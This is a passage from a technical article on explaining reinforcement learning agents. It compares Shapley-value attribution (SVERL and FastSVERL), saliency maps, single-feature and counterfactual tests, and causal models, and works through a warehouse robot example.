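The Shapley value, a popular way of dividing credit among features, can make the explanation of a single decision depend on how often the agent visits other states. To compute it, the analyst must decide what the agent would do if it lacked some of its information, and the main version for reinforcement learning bases the answer on the states the agent visits. If a warehouse robot brakes with an obstacle ahead and the lamp on, the credit each feature receives can therefore depend on the robot's time in other states, though that time seemingly should not affect why it braked.

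### Dividing credit among features

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the result of a game among cooperating players. Let v(C) be the result that a group of players C achieves without the others. In a game with n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every group C that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The weights make φᵢ the average of what i adds over all the orders in which the players could join.

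*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together and no party can pass one alone, so each party, even the one with 2 seats, has a Shapley value of 1/3.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies four axioms:

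- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- Symmetry: players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.
- Linearity: if two games are combined in a weighted sum, so are the players' values.

To explain a policy, the analyst treats the features as players and the probability of the action as the result. Shapley's proof applies only once v, the function that gives the result for each subset of players, is fixed. A policy takes a complete state as its input, so the analyst has to define its output for a state with missing features.

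### Hiding features from a policy

Beechey and colleagues call their method SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, and first presented it in 2023. When only the features in C are known, SVERL averages the policy over the visited states that share their values:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · π(a|s′), where the sum runs over states s′.

Here s_C stands for the known values, and p(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of the agent's time in states with those values that it spends in s′. These shares come from the average form of the occupation measure. When no values are known, v is the overall frequency of the action.

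For the robot at O = 1 and L = 1, leaving out the aisle, the log gives these values for braking:

| Known features | Matching steps | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 190/1,000 = 0.19 |
| Lamp on | 190 | 180/190 = 0.947 |
| Obstacle present | 190 | 190/190 = 1 |
| Both | 180 | 180/180 = 1 |

If the obstacle joins first, it adds 0.81 and the lamp then adds nothing. If the lamp joins first, it adds 0.757 and the obstacle adds the remaining 0.053. Averaging the two orders gives the obstacle 0.43 and the lamp 0.38. Including the aisle hardly changes these values. At (1,1,1), the obstacle gets 0.44, the lamp 0.38 and the aisle −0.01.

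The lamp therefore receives 47 per cent of the credit for an action on which it has neither a direct nor a total effect. Beechey and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving car follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances printed on them. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Since each arrow always appears with the same distance, the arrow or the distance alone is enough to predict the turn, and SVERL assigns each 0.25 for the car's right turn at the first junction.

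Beechey and colleagues justify their choice of v by proving that, among all policies that use only the features in C, the visit-weighted average minimises the expected squared difference from the original policy in the action's probability over visited states. This holds because a policy limited to C must give the same output in all states that have the same values for those features, and the single output that minimises squared error across such a group is its visit-weighted mean.

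For the robot, the best policy based only on the lamp brakes with probability 0.947 when the lamp is on and 0.012 when it is off. Its mean squared error is about 0.019, compared with 0.154 for a policy that brakes with probability 0.19 regardless of the lamp. The proposition therefore describes the best imitation of the robot from partial information, which may differ from what the robot would do if its obstacle detector failed.

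Beechey and colleagues also considered training a new agent without the hidden features, but rejected this because the new agent would be solving a different problem. They rejected replacing the hidden features with a special "unknown" value because an agent that never encountered that value in training would not have learned to treat it as missing information.

Because the average is over visits, the explanation of a decision can change while the state and the policy stay the same. If the robot's twelve stops at (1,1,1) last 100 steps each instead of ten, the robot brakes most of the time, with v(∅) = 0.61. The obstacle's credit for braking at O = 1, L = 1 then falls from 0.43 to 0.20, and the lamp's from 0.38 to 0.19.

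### Should a feature that the policy ignores receive credit?

The main alternative is to average over the marginal distribution. The analyst keeps the known values and draws the hidden ones from all visited states, whether or not those states match the known values. With the lamp known to be on, the robot still faces an obstacle in 190 of 1,000 draws, so v(lamp) falls from 0.947 to 0.19. The other three values do not change, so the obstacle now gets 0.81 and the lamp gets 0.

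The two candidates for v(lamp) appeared earlier in the robot's causal model, as P(brake | L = 1) = 0.947 and P(brake | do(L = 1)) = 0.19.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, argued for the marginal form because it always gives zero to a feature that the model never uses. Conditional averaging still satisfies Shapley's nullity axiom, since the lamp adds something to a group with no other information. The critics want a stronger rule about the function itself. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) formulates a weaker rule, under which a feature must receive zero only if neither the model nor the distribution of the data varies with it. The lamp is exempt because the distribution of the data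 varies with it.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the conditional form is highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose the robot logs its battery level to so many decimal places that no value occurs twice. Each reading then matches exactly one step, so when an analyst averages over matching steps, the battery alone predicts the action perfectly. At O = 1, L = 1, the obstacle and the battery each get 0.28 and the lamp gets 0.25, although the robot never uses the battery reading.

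Beechey and colleagues credit Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, with the objection that the marginal form combines values that cannot occur together. With a perfect sensor, it would evaluate the robot with an obstacle ahead and the lamp off, which never happens in the warehouse.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional form but allow either. They argue that a policy's response to an undefined state cannot be interpreted, and that neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so the guarantee of zero attribution for unused features rarely matters. The second argument is weak because if a network barely uses the lamp, the lamp's marginal attribution would typically be close to zero, while its conditional attribution could still be 0.38.

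Practice is also divided between the conditional and marginal forms. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard. But TreeSHAP, a program for explaining models built from decision trees, implements the marginal form, according to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022). The SHAP software package that many earlier studies of reinforcement learning agents used also implements the marginal form.

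Conditional averaging measures how much a feature's value helps to predict the action. Someone on a gallery who can see the lamp but not the floor can use the lamp to predict very well when the robot will brake. Marginal averaging instead measures what the policy computes from the feature. It changes that input while drawing the others from their usual values, which gives an average of direct effects.

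The two robots with the perfect sensor make the difference plain. Here both are braking:

| Robot | Conditional: obstacle / lamp | Marginal: obstacle / lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the obstacle | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0 |
| Follows the lamp | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0 / 0.82 |

The robots share an occupation measure, so their conditional attributions must match. Marginal averaging distinguishes them, but only by evaluating each policy in states with an obstacle and no lamp, or a lamp and no obstacle. These are the impossible states that critics of the marginal form object to. An analyst has to evaluate the policy in these states to find out which feature it uses, and must therefore trust its output on inputs it never receives.

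Marginal averaging does not remove the influence of visit frequencies either. Take the robot that sounds its horn when exactly one of two doors is open, and suppose the left door is open half the time, independently of the right one. The horn is sounding because the left door is open and the right one is closed:

| Right door open | Credit to left door | Credit to right door |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of steps | 0.40 | 0.10 |
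| 50% of steps | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% of steps | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The doors are independent, so both forms give these numbers. Shapley values correctly credit both doors in every row, but the split depends on how often someone opens the right door.

Marginal averaging also doesn't measure total effects. It gives the obstacle zero for the robot that follows the lamp, even though obstacles make that robot brake by switching the lamp on. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses causal knowledge to change the averaging, counting only orders in which causes join before their effects. For the original robot, with conditional values, this gives the obstacle 0.81 and the lamp 0. But for a robot that followed only the lamp in the original warehouse, it would give the obstacle 0.76 and the lamp 0.05. Those values are a reasonable account of where the braking originates, but they are misleading about what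 the policy reads, since it reads only the lamp.

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms and that people easily read too much into them. They did so themselves in their 2023 paper, where they accidentally swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates in a taxi simulation and still found a way to interpret the swapped numbers.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

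SVERL can attribute an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions to features. Behaviour is the probability of an action, the outcome is the agent's expected return, and a prediction is an estimate of that return by the agent or an observer. To explain outcomes, SVERL hides features from the policy only in the state under study and lets the agent act with full information in every other state. To explain predictions, it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and averages the estimated return over visited states that match the known features.

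At the car's first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The sign affects the car's behaviour there but not its return, so the outcome attributions are zero. At the second junction, turning left reaches the destination and gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1. The arrow and the distance each get an outcome attribution of 2.5.

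If the agent has two actions and faces the state only once in a run, a feature's outcome attribution is its behaviour attribution for one action times the difference in return between that action and the other. At the second junction this is 0.25 · 10 = 2.5, and at the first it is 0.25 · 0 = 0. For the robot, which loses 100 points for a collision and 1 for a stop, the difference is 99, so the obstacle gets 42.7 points and the lamp 37.5. Outcome attributions therefore reflect both a feature's influence on the decision and the decision's importance, but they still give the lamp undeserved credit because the behaviour attributions do.

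Prediction attributions can differ sharply from both. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw. In one position, the agent must block a row or lose. The opponent's two marks have the highest outcome attributions because the agent would fail to block if it could not see them. All nine squares have prediction attributions of zero because the expected return is the same in every position.

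Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function, so they explained the agent's predictions. Treating their results as reasons for its actions would be a mistake even if no one disputed the averaging. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes another quantity, the gap in value between the best action and an alternative.

### Learning the attributions

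Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. With n features there are 2ⁿ groups, and each may require an average over the whole state space. Beechey and colleagues describe Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid as close to the feasible limit. It has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which gives some 11 billion combinations of group and state.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation with two neural networks, in a method they call FastSVERL:

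1. Draw states as often as the agent visits them, and hide a random set of features by replacing them with a value that never occurs.
2. Train the first network to predict the policy's action probabilities from what remains. It cannot distinguish states that look alike after the replacement, so its best prediction is their average, v(C).
3. Train the second network to output one attribution per feature, such that the attributions in each group C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅). Groups count according to weights derived from the Shapley formula.
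4. Spread any remaining discrepancy equally over the features, so that the total equals π(a|s) − v(∅).

The robot example shows why this works. The target is 0.81 for the obstacle alone and 0.757 for the lamp alone. These add up to 1.567, which is 0.757 more than the required total of 0.81. Subtracting half of the excess from each gives the exact Shapley values, which round to 0.43 and 0.38.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained perfectly, recovers the exact values in every state the agent visits. They offer no such guarantee for other states, where conditional averages may be undefined.

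They tested accuracy on small versions of Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code from clues. In the smallest version, with 8 features and 53 states, the networks for behaviour and outcomes had mean squared errors below 0.01 against exact values. For probabilities, this means a typical error of up to 0.1, which is small compared with the lamp's 0.38 but not with the aisle's −0.01. Errors in the behaviour network also made the outcome network less accurate.

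In a set of grid worlds, the amount of training grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. The largest Mastermind game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training the two networks to explain behaviour in that game took about 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates, similar to what two smaller games with 24 and 30 features required.

Nobody can check the true accuracy in games of this size. The second network's training error only measures its agreement with the first network, which may be wrong. The first network's final error of about 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because these games have 81 possible actions. If the policy is deterministic, assigning a probability of 1/81 to every action would already give an error of 0.012.

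One variant reduces computation by omitting the first network. To estimate v(C) during training, it draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. These estimates are noisy but correct on average. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and was as accurate as training with exact values. With continuous features, however, exact matches are rare, and Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that stored experience only sparsely covers the states an agent visits.

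### Visits from earlier policies

Sometimes the only available data come from the agent's training, when it followed earlier policies. SVERL needs the visit frequencies of the current policy, so each stored state should count in proportion to

(how often the current policy visits it) / (how often it occurs in the stored data).

Neither frequency is known, so Beechey and Şimşek substitute π(a|s)/πₜ(a|s), the probability of the stored action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

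This ratio corrects the mix of actions rather than the mix of states. Suppose an earlier version of the robot braked at obstacles only half the time, while the current version always does. Stored braking steps at obstacles get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and stored driving steps get 0. Since they are equally common, the average weight is 1, so obstacle states count exactly as much as they did before the correction. The same is true in general, provided that the earlier policy sometimes took every action that the current one takes:

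Σ πₜ(a|s) · π(a|s)/πₜ(a|s) = Σ π(a|s) = 1, where the sums run over actions.

In expectation, therefore, the conditional averages still reflect which states the earlier policies visited. Reweighting nevertheless reduced the error in the smallest Mastermind game, although fresh data from the current policy gave a lower error. The gain must come from something else, possibly because a finite store lacks rare actions with very large weights. In a grid world with seven states, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights, and reweighting helped only after Beechey and Şimşek divided the weights in each batch by their sum.

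If new data are available, the explanation networks can also train alongside the agent. Their errors rose sharply when the policy changed quickly, but stayed fairly low when the networks received 10 or 50 updates for each policy update.

### Averaging attributions over visited states

A separate explanation for every decision is too much to read, so analysts often want one number per feature. The obvious summary is the average attribution over the states the agent visits. For behaviour, Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always zero, whatever the policy. The robot's conditional attributions for braking illustrate the result:

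| Obstacle, lamp | Share of steps | Credit to obstacle | Credit to lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0, 1 | 0.01 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 1, 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average, ignoring signs | | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Averaged over all visits, v(C) equals the overall braking rate of 0.19 for every group C, so adding a feature to a group never changes the average. The same is true for predictions. With marginal averaging, each feature's average Shapley value is still zero, because hiding a group of features gives the same overall average as hiding all the others, so the terms of the Shapley formula cancel.

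Ignoring the signs gives a usable ranking, but it makes the lamp look almost as important as the obstacle. With marginal averaging, the same summary gives 0.31 for the obstacle and 0 for the lamp. The average also hides the two rare states in which obstacle and lamp disagree. In those states, the obstacle has the larger attribution, and the sign of that attribution matches what the robot does.

Another option is to average only over the steps in which the robot brakes. This weights states by P(s | brake), the quantity that the IBM explainer ranks. The resulting attributions are 0.46 for the obstacle and 0.35 for the lamp, and they describe what typically distinguishes braking from the robot's usual behaviour.

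Outcome attributions need not average to zero. If each of the robot's choices affects only the current step, with the same penalties for collisions and stops as before, the obstacle's attribution averages 8.7 points and the lamp's 6.7. The robot spends 80 per cent of its time in the empty states, but they contribute less than 0.1 points to the obstacle's average, while the rare state with an obstacle and no lamp contributes 0.9. The average therefore gives high-stakes decisions more weight than their frequency alone would. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether this average is useful, and neither they nor Beechey and Şimşek have tested whether any of these attributions help users understand an agent.

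## What does changing one input at a time show?

Marginal Shapley values come from running a policy on altered states and averaging the results. The plainest causal test skips the averaging and measures one direct effect in one state. The analyst changes a single feature from xᵢ to xᵢ′, leaves the rest of the state, s₋ᵢ, as it is, and runs the policy again. For action a, the effect is

π(a | xᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − π(a | xᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

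The warehouse robot brakes at (1,1,1), and testing that state's three features takes three more queries. At (0,1,1) it drives on, so removing the obstacle has an effect of −1 on braking. At (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) it still brakes, so the lamp and the aisle have no effect. Only the obstacle has an effect in the other seven states too, as the robot's rule implies. The IBM explainer gave the aisle as the reason for braking, but the query at (1,1,0) alone casts doubt on that.

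The test requires access to the policy but not a causal graph. In the warehouse, a sensor links the lamp to the obstacle, but an analyst who types in both values bypasses the sensor and doesn't need to know how it works. Measuring effects that pass through other features, such as an obstacle switching on a lamp that the policy reads, does require a causal model. An analyst who has only a log, or whose product accepts only live sensor data, can't run the test.

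*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2009 method that tests each feature separately while holding the others fixed. The method measures relevance using the value function, so it finds the features that matter for the expected return, which may differ from those that determine the action.

### From bright pixels to claims about behaviour

Many agents play video games from the screen, so their inputs are pixels. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the agent's output. One common method blurs a small region, runs the policy again and measures how much the action probabilities change. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives each region a score proportional to the average of ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖, where s′ is the altered image.

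Such a map already shows the effect of changing inputs, but only of changing pixels. People use it to draw conclusions about strategy, which go well beyond that evidence. For example, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent whose map showed little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to one predictable opponent.

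Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

They then trained agents on two Atari games and tested three claims of their own, using versions of the games in which they could move objects or change numbers directly. Because they edited the game rather than the image, the screen still showed a properly drawn scene.

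In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap that lets the ball get behind the wall. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which seemed to support the claim. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right, so its brightness depended heavily on location.

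In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The brightness over time stayed almost the same in every case, but the agent's reward changed, typically because the agent died early. Correlations between changes in brightness and reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

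The map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing the number on the screen affected how well the agent played. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing normally or dying early, so it didn't show how the score affected the agent's play.

The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Moving enemies closer or further away produced no reliable trend in their brightness on the saliency map, although the estimates were noisy. The experiment measured how distance affected the saliency map, not the agent's movements, so the agent may still have avoided nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory.

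When two features move together, an importance map can fail to show which one the agent relies on. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle and the ball are nearly always at similar heights. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues in which the importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. The agent was using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was, although an observer would assume from the maps that it tracked the ball itself. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moved made the agent play worse.

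Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to 17 games with about 30 altered versions, most intended to be no harder for people. Every type of agent scored significantly worse overall on the altered versions. This is good evidence that agents rely on details people can do without, but because the scores cover whole episodes, they don't show which feature changed which action.

### Testing explanations written in words

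Language models can now turn the output of explanation tools into readable prose, which makes unsupported claims more persuasive. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called FAX that tests such prose before a user sees it. FAX splits a draft explanation into separate claims, then tests each uncertain claim by editing the state and running the policy on it. For example, if a draft attributes an action to the agent's interest in iron, FAX can remove the iron-related features and check whether the action changes. It drops or rewrites claims that fail the test.

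FAX was tested on three agents trained with different rewards to play Crafter, an open-world survival game. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The test set contained 41 combinations of agent, state and question. To score each explanation, a language model derived five predictions from it, each of the form "after this edit, the agent will do that", and a program ran the agent to check them.

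| Method | Share of predictions correct | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Tools and a draft, no tests | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Draft revised by reflection, no tests | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Fewer than one in five of the untested explanations' predictions came true, even though the explanations seemed informative. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped, which suggests that the gain came from the tests.

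Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The comparison may also favor FAX, because both the verification and the scoring use edited states. An explanation that reports the result of one edit can make a similar edit easier to predict. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give an untested method the same number of extra queries, and they ran no study with human readers.

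### How far to change a feature, and to what value

FAX rejects a claim if removing the feature leaves the action unchanged. But an unchanged action may only mean that the analyst chose a poor replacement value. For example, the robot that measures the distance to the nearest object and brakes below 2 metres will brake at a reading of 1.2 metres. Changing the reading to 1.3 leaves it braking, but changing it to 5 makes it drive on. Setting the reading to 0, a common way to blank out an input, also leaves the robot braking, because a distance of zero means that it is touching something.

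Images raise the same problem. Zuo and colleagues list several ways to hide a pixel, including blurring, cropping, and setting it to zero or another constant. In their tests, replacing it with the game's background worked best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind. A result is easier to interpret if it gives both the original and the replacement value, as in "the robot would have driven on at 5 metres instead of 1.2". For a single numerical feature, the analyst can also try the whole range and report the threshold where the action changes, here 2 metres.

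A discrete action can hide a feature's influence even when the replacement value is sensible. One remedy is to look at the probabilities of the actions, or at the raw scores from which a network computes them. Suppose a network brakes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where the score is z = 5 · (2 − distance). Increasing the distance by 0.2 metres has these effects:

| Distance | More likely action | Probability of braking | Score |
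|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 → 2.1 m | brake → drive on | 0.62 → 0.38 | 0.5 → −0.5 |
| 1.2 → 1.4 m | brake → brake | 0.98 → 0.95 | 4 → 3 |
| 0.5 → 0.7 m | brake → brake | 0.9994 → 0.9985 | 7.5 → 6.5 |

The score falls by 1 every time. The probability hardly changes at short distances (saturation), and the action changes only near the threshold. The score is therefore the most sensitive sign that the policy uses distance, while the action shows whether a change of 0.2 metres would have made a practical difference. An analyst who reports only scores will find that nearly every input to a neural network has a small effect.

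### When either of two causes is enough

An action can also stay the same because another feature is sufficient to produce it. Suppose a robot brakes if there is an obstacle or a red signal:

| Obstacle | Red signal | Action | After changing only the obstacle | After changing only the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | brake | brake | brake |
| 1 | 0 | brake | drive on | brake |
| 0 | 1 | brake | brake | drive on |
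| 0 | 0 | drive on | brake | brake |

When the obstacle and the signal are both present, changing either one alone has no effect, so the test seems to show that nothing makes the robot brake. FAX's rule would reject both "it braked because of the obstacle" and "it braked because of the signal", although each was enough on its own. Both direct effects are zero in that state, but that doesn't mean the policy ignores the two inputs. Pearl's definition only requires an effect in at least one setting of the other inputs, and the obstacle has one whenever the signal is off.

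Action probabilities sometimes reveal such a backup cause. If a network implements the rule with the score 6 · obstacle + 6 · signal − 3, removing one of two causes lowers the braking probability from 0.9999 to 0.95. With a hard rule, the probability doesn't change.

Changing several features together is more reliable than changing one at a time. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches outwards from the current state, trying the smallest changes first, until it finds a state in which the agent would act differently. The paper calls the nearest such state a minimal counterfactual. When the obstacle and the signal are both present, no single change alters the action, and the search finds that changing both does.

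Their method also maps the connected region of states around the original in which the action stays the same. They applied it to an agent that drives a simulated taxi. At a square where the trained agent picks up a passenger, the region contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. The agent was therefore sensitive to location, which matters at a pickup, and ignored the destination, which doesn't matter yet. In another state, where the agent was driving south, the region contained 125 states.

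The number of joint changes to test grows quickly. Twenty binary features give 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Changing enough features will also flip almost any action, so only the smallest sets provide much evidence about the cause. A random control also helps. *D'BEAST* (2026) includes one in a different setting, where it explains driving decisions by removing experiences from the training log. Removing the same number of unrelated experiences should leave the decision unchanged.

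Changing one input at a time overstates the combined effect of two inputs when an action requires both. If a robot braked only when it saw an obstacle and a red signal together, removing either would stop the braking. Each input would have the full effect, so adding the two effects would count one action twice. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) builds a similar case into the steps of a language-model agent, where the outcome is bad only if two steps both fail. Its Shapley estimate divides responsibility almost equally between the steps, at 0.44 and 0.45. These sum to 0.89, close to the exact total of 0.91.

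### Changed states that never occur

The objection that marginal Shapley values use impossible states applies here too. In the warehouse with the perfect sensor, changing only the lamp means giving the robot an obstacle with the lamp off, which never happens there. Even if the policy's output for that state is extrapolation, it is still a fact about this policy, and it matters in practice if the bulb burns out.

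But the answer may reveal little about what the agent learned. Suppose a network's braking score is w_O · O + w_L · L − 3. Obstacle and lamp always have the same value in training, so each step of plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Say training ends with w_O = 3.1 and w_L = 2.9. Removing the lamp gives a score of 0.1 and the robot still brakes, while removing the obstacle gives −0.1 and the robot drives on. Judged by the chosen action, only the obstacle matters, but this is an accident of the starting values. The probability of braking gives a fairer picture, since it falls from 0.95 to 0.52 without the lamp and to 0.48 without the obstacle.

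Researchers disagree on how to treat such states. Elashkin and Grumberg include them to probe the policy in situations that ordinary runs don't reach. Kim and colleagues count a test as inconclusive if it uses an impossible state or an edit that changes several meaningful things at once. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's function may not be well defined on the blurred or masked images used to make saliency maps.

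*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) avoids impossible states by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose differently. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms, which are low when the sequence is short, when the agent would be likely to take those actions, and when chance events seldom prevent the intended result. It requires a copy of the environment to test the sequences. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes another version that changes the agent's past instead of looking ahead.

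A reachable state is useful to someone who wants to know how to get a different decision, but less useful for identifying a direct effect, because reaching it may change several features. With the perfect sensor, it can't separate the obstacle's effect from the lamp's, for the same reason that steering the robot into rarely visited states couldn't.

### Changing what is inside the network

Changing one pixel at a time reveals little, because no single pixel represents an obstacle. Editing the game itself works if someone has built a suitable simulator. Another option is to find where the network represents a concept and change that representation.

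Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They wanted to know whether the agent plans ahead. Changing a single input could not test for a plan directly, because a plan is not an input.

They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the picture of the board. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

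To test for use, they changed the internal activity g at a chosen square and let the agent continue:

g′ = g + w,

where w is the probe's vector for a concept such as "never step here". They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

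| Layer of the network | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The probe vectors redirected the agent much more often than random vectors did, which is good evidence that these representations influence its behaviour. This control matters because random vectors alone produced the long route in about 30 per cent of cases in most columns, and their success varied widely from vector to vector. The levels were hand-made and the agent saw a symbolic grid instead of pixels, so the study doesn't show that the method works equally well on raw images.

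*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about language models. A sentence can describe an internal state precisely enough for a program to reconstruct it and still be wrong about what the state does. Intervening on the state can expose this error even when reconstruction succeeds.

Access to a system's internals doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience, including disabling parts, to a microprocessor whose workings were fully known. The results looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console, which uses a close relative of that chip, so that researchers can check modern explanation methods against a known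 mechanism. They have so far shown only that this is feasible.

The states used to train the probes also limit what internal interventions can show. Suppose the warehouse robot used a camera, and an analyst trained a probe to detect obstacles in images from the warehouse with the perfect sensor. The obstacle and the lamp always appear together there, so the probe might have learned to detect the lamp. If adding the probe's vector in an empty aisle made the robot brake, that would show that the representation drives braking. The analyst would still need an image with only the obstacle or only the lamp to find out which one it represents.

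## What does a causal model of the agent and its environment add?

Changing one input at a time shows which features the policy's output depends on. It doesn't show what the agent would do if something changed in the world, because other features would change too. If someone moves a pallet out of the warehouse robot's way, the proximity sensor also switches off the lamp. To predict the robot's action, an analyst needs to know how the features affect one another. A causal model describes these effects, but it depends on assumptions about the environment that nobody can check by querying the policy.

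### Letting a change spread

Wang and colleagues use a causal model to estimate each feature's total effect on a particular action. They assume that the analyst already has the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Some arrows connect features of the same state, some lead from features to the action, and some lead from one time step to the next. The graph doesn't include the equations, so the analyst has to learn them:

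1. For each variable Vᵢ, fit an equation Vᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Vᵢ) + Uᵢ to the agent's recorded trajectories, where Uᵢ is noise.
2. For the state and action in question, calculate each noise term by subtracting the fitted value from the actual one.
3. Add a small amount δ to one feature, or flip the feature if it is either true or false.
4. Recalculate everything that depends on this feature, keeping the noise terms as they were.
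5. Compare the new action with the original one.

The importance of feature i is

wᵢ = |A(sᵢ + δ) − a| / δ,

where a is the original action and A(sᵢ + δ) is the action after the change has spread. In their tests, Wang and colleagues average the results for an increase and a decrease of δ. Keeping the noise terms fixed ties the answer to one situation, with its own weather or its own luck at cards, instead of an average over many.

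Suppose the warehouse robot follows the lamp and is braking at (1,1,1), with an obstacle ahead, the lamp on and a narrow aisle. In narrow aisles, the lamp's average value is 120/130 = 0.92 with an obstacle and 10/610 = 0.02 without one. The lamp's actual value is 1, so its noise term is 0.08. If the analyst removes the obstacle, the lamp's value falls to about 0.09, which is close to off, and the robot drives on. The obstacle therefore has a total effect on the braking. Changing only the obstacle input would leave the lamp on and the robot braking.

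The absolute value in the formula hides whether a feature raises or lowers the action. In a one-step test problem, with the constants Wang and colleagues chose, the action rises by 1 for each unit of one feature if the others stay fixed, but falls by about 5.9 if a second feature responds to the change. The score is 5.9, so a reader can't tell from it that the total effect has the opposite sign to the direct one.

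### Rain that the policy never observes

In their irrigation example, a policy decides each day how much water to give a crop. It uses humidity, crop weight and solar radiation:

irrigation = (radiation² − 0.4 · humidity) · (1.6 · crop weight + 0.2) / 0.6.

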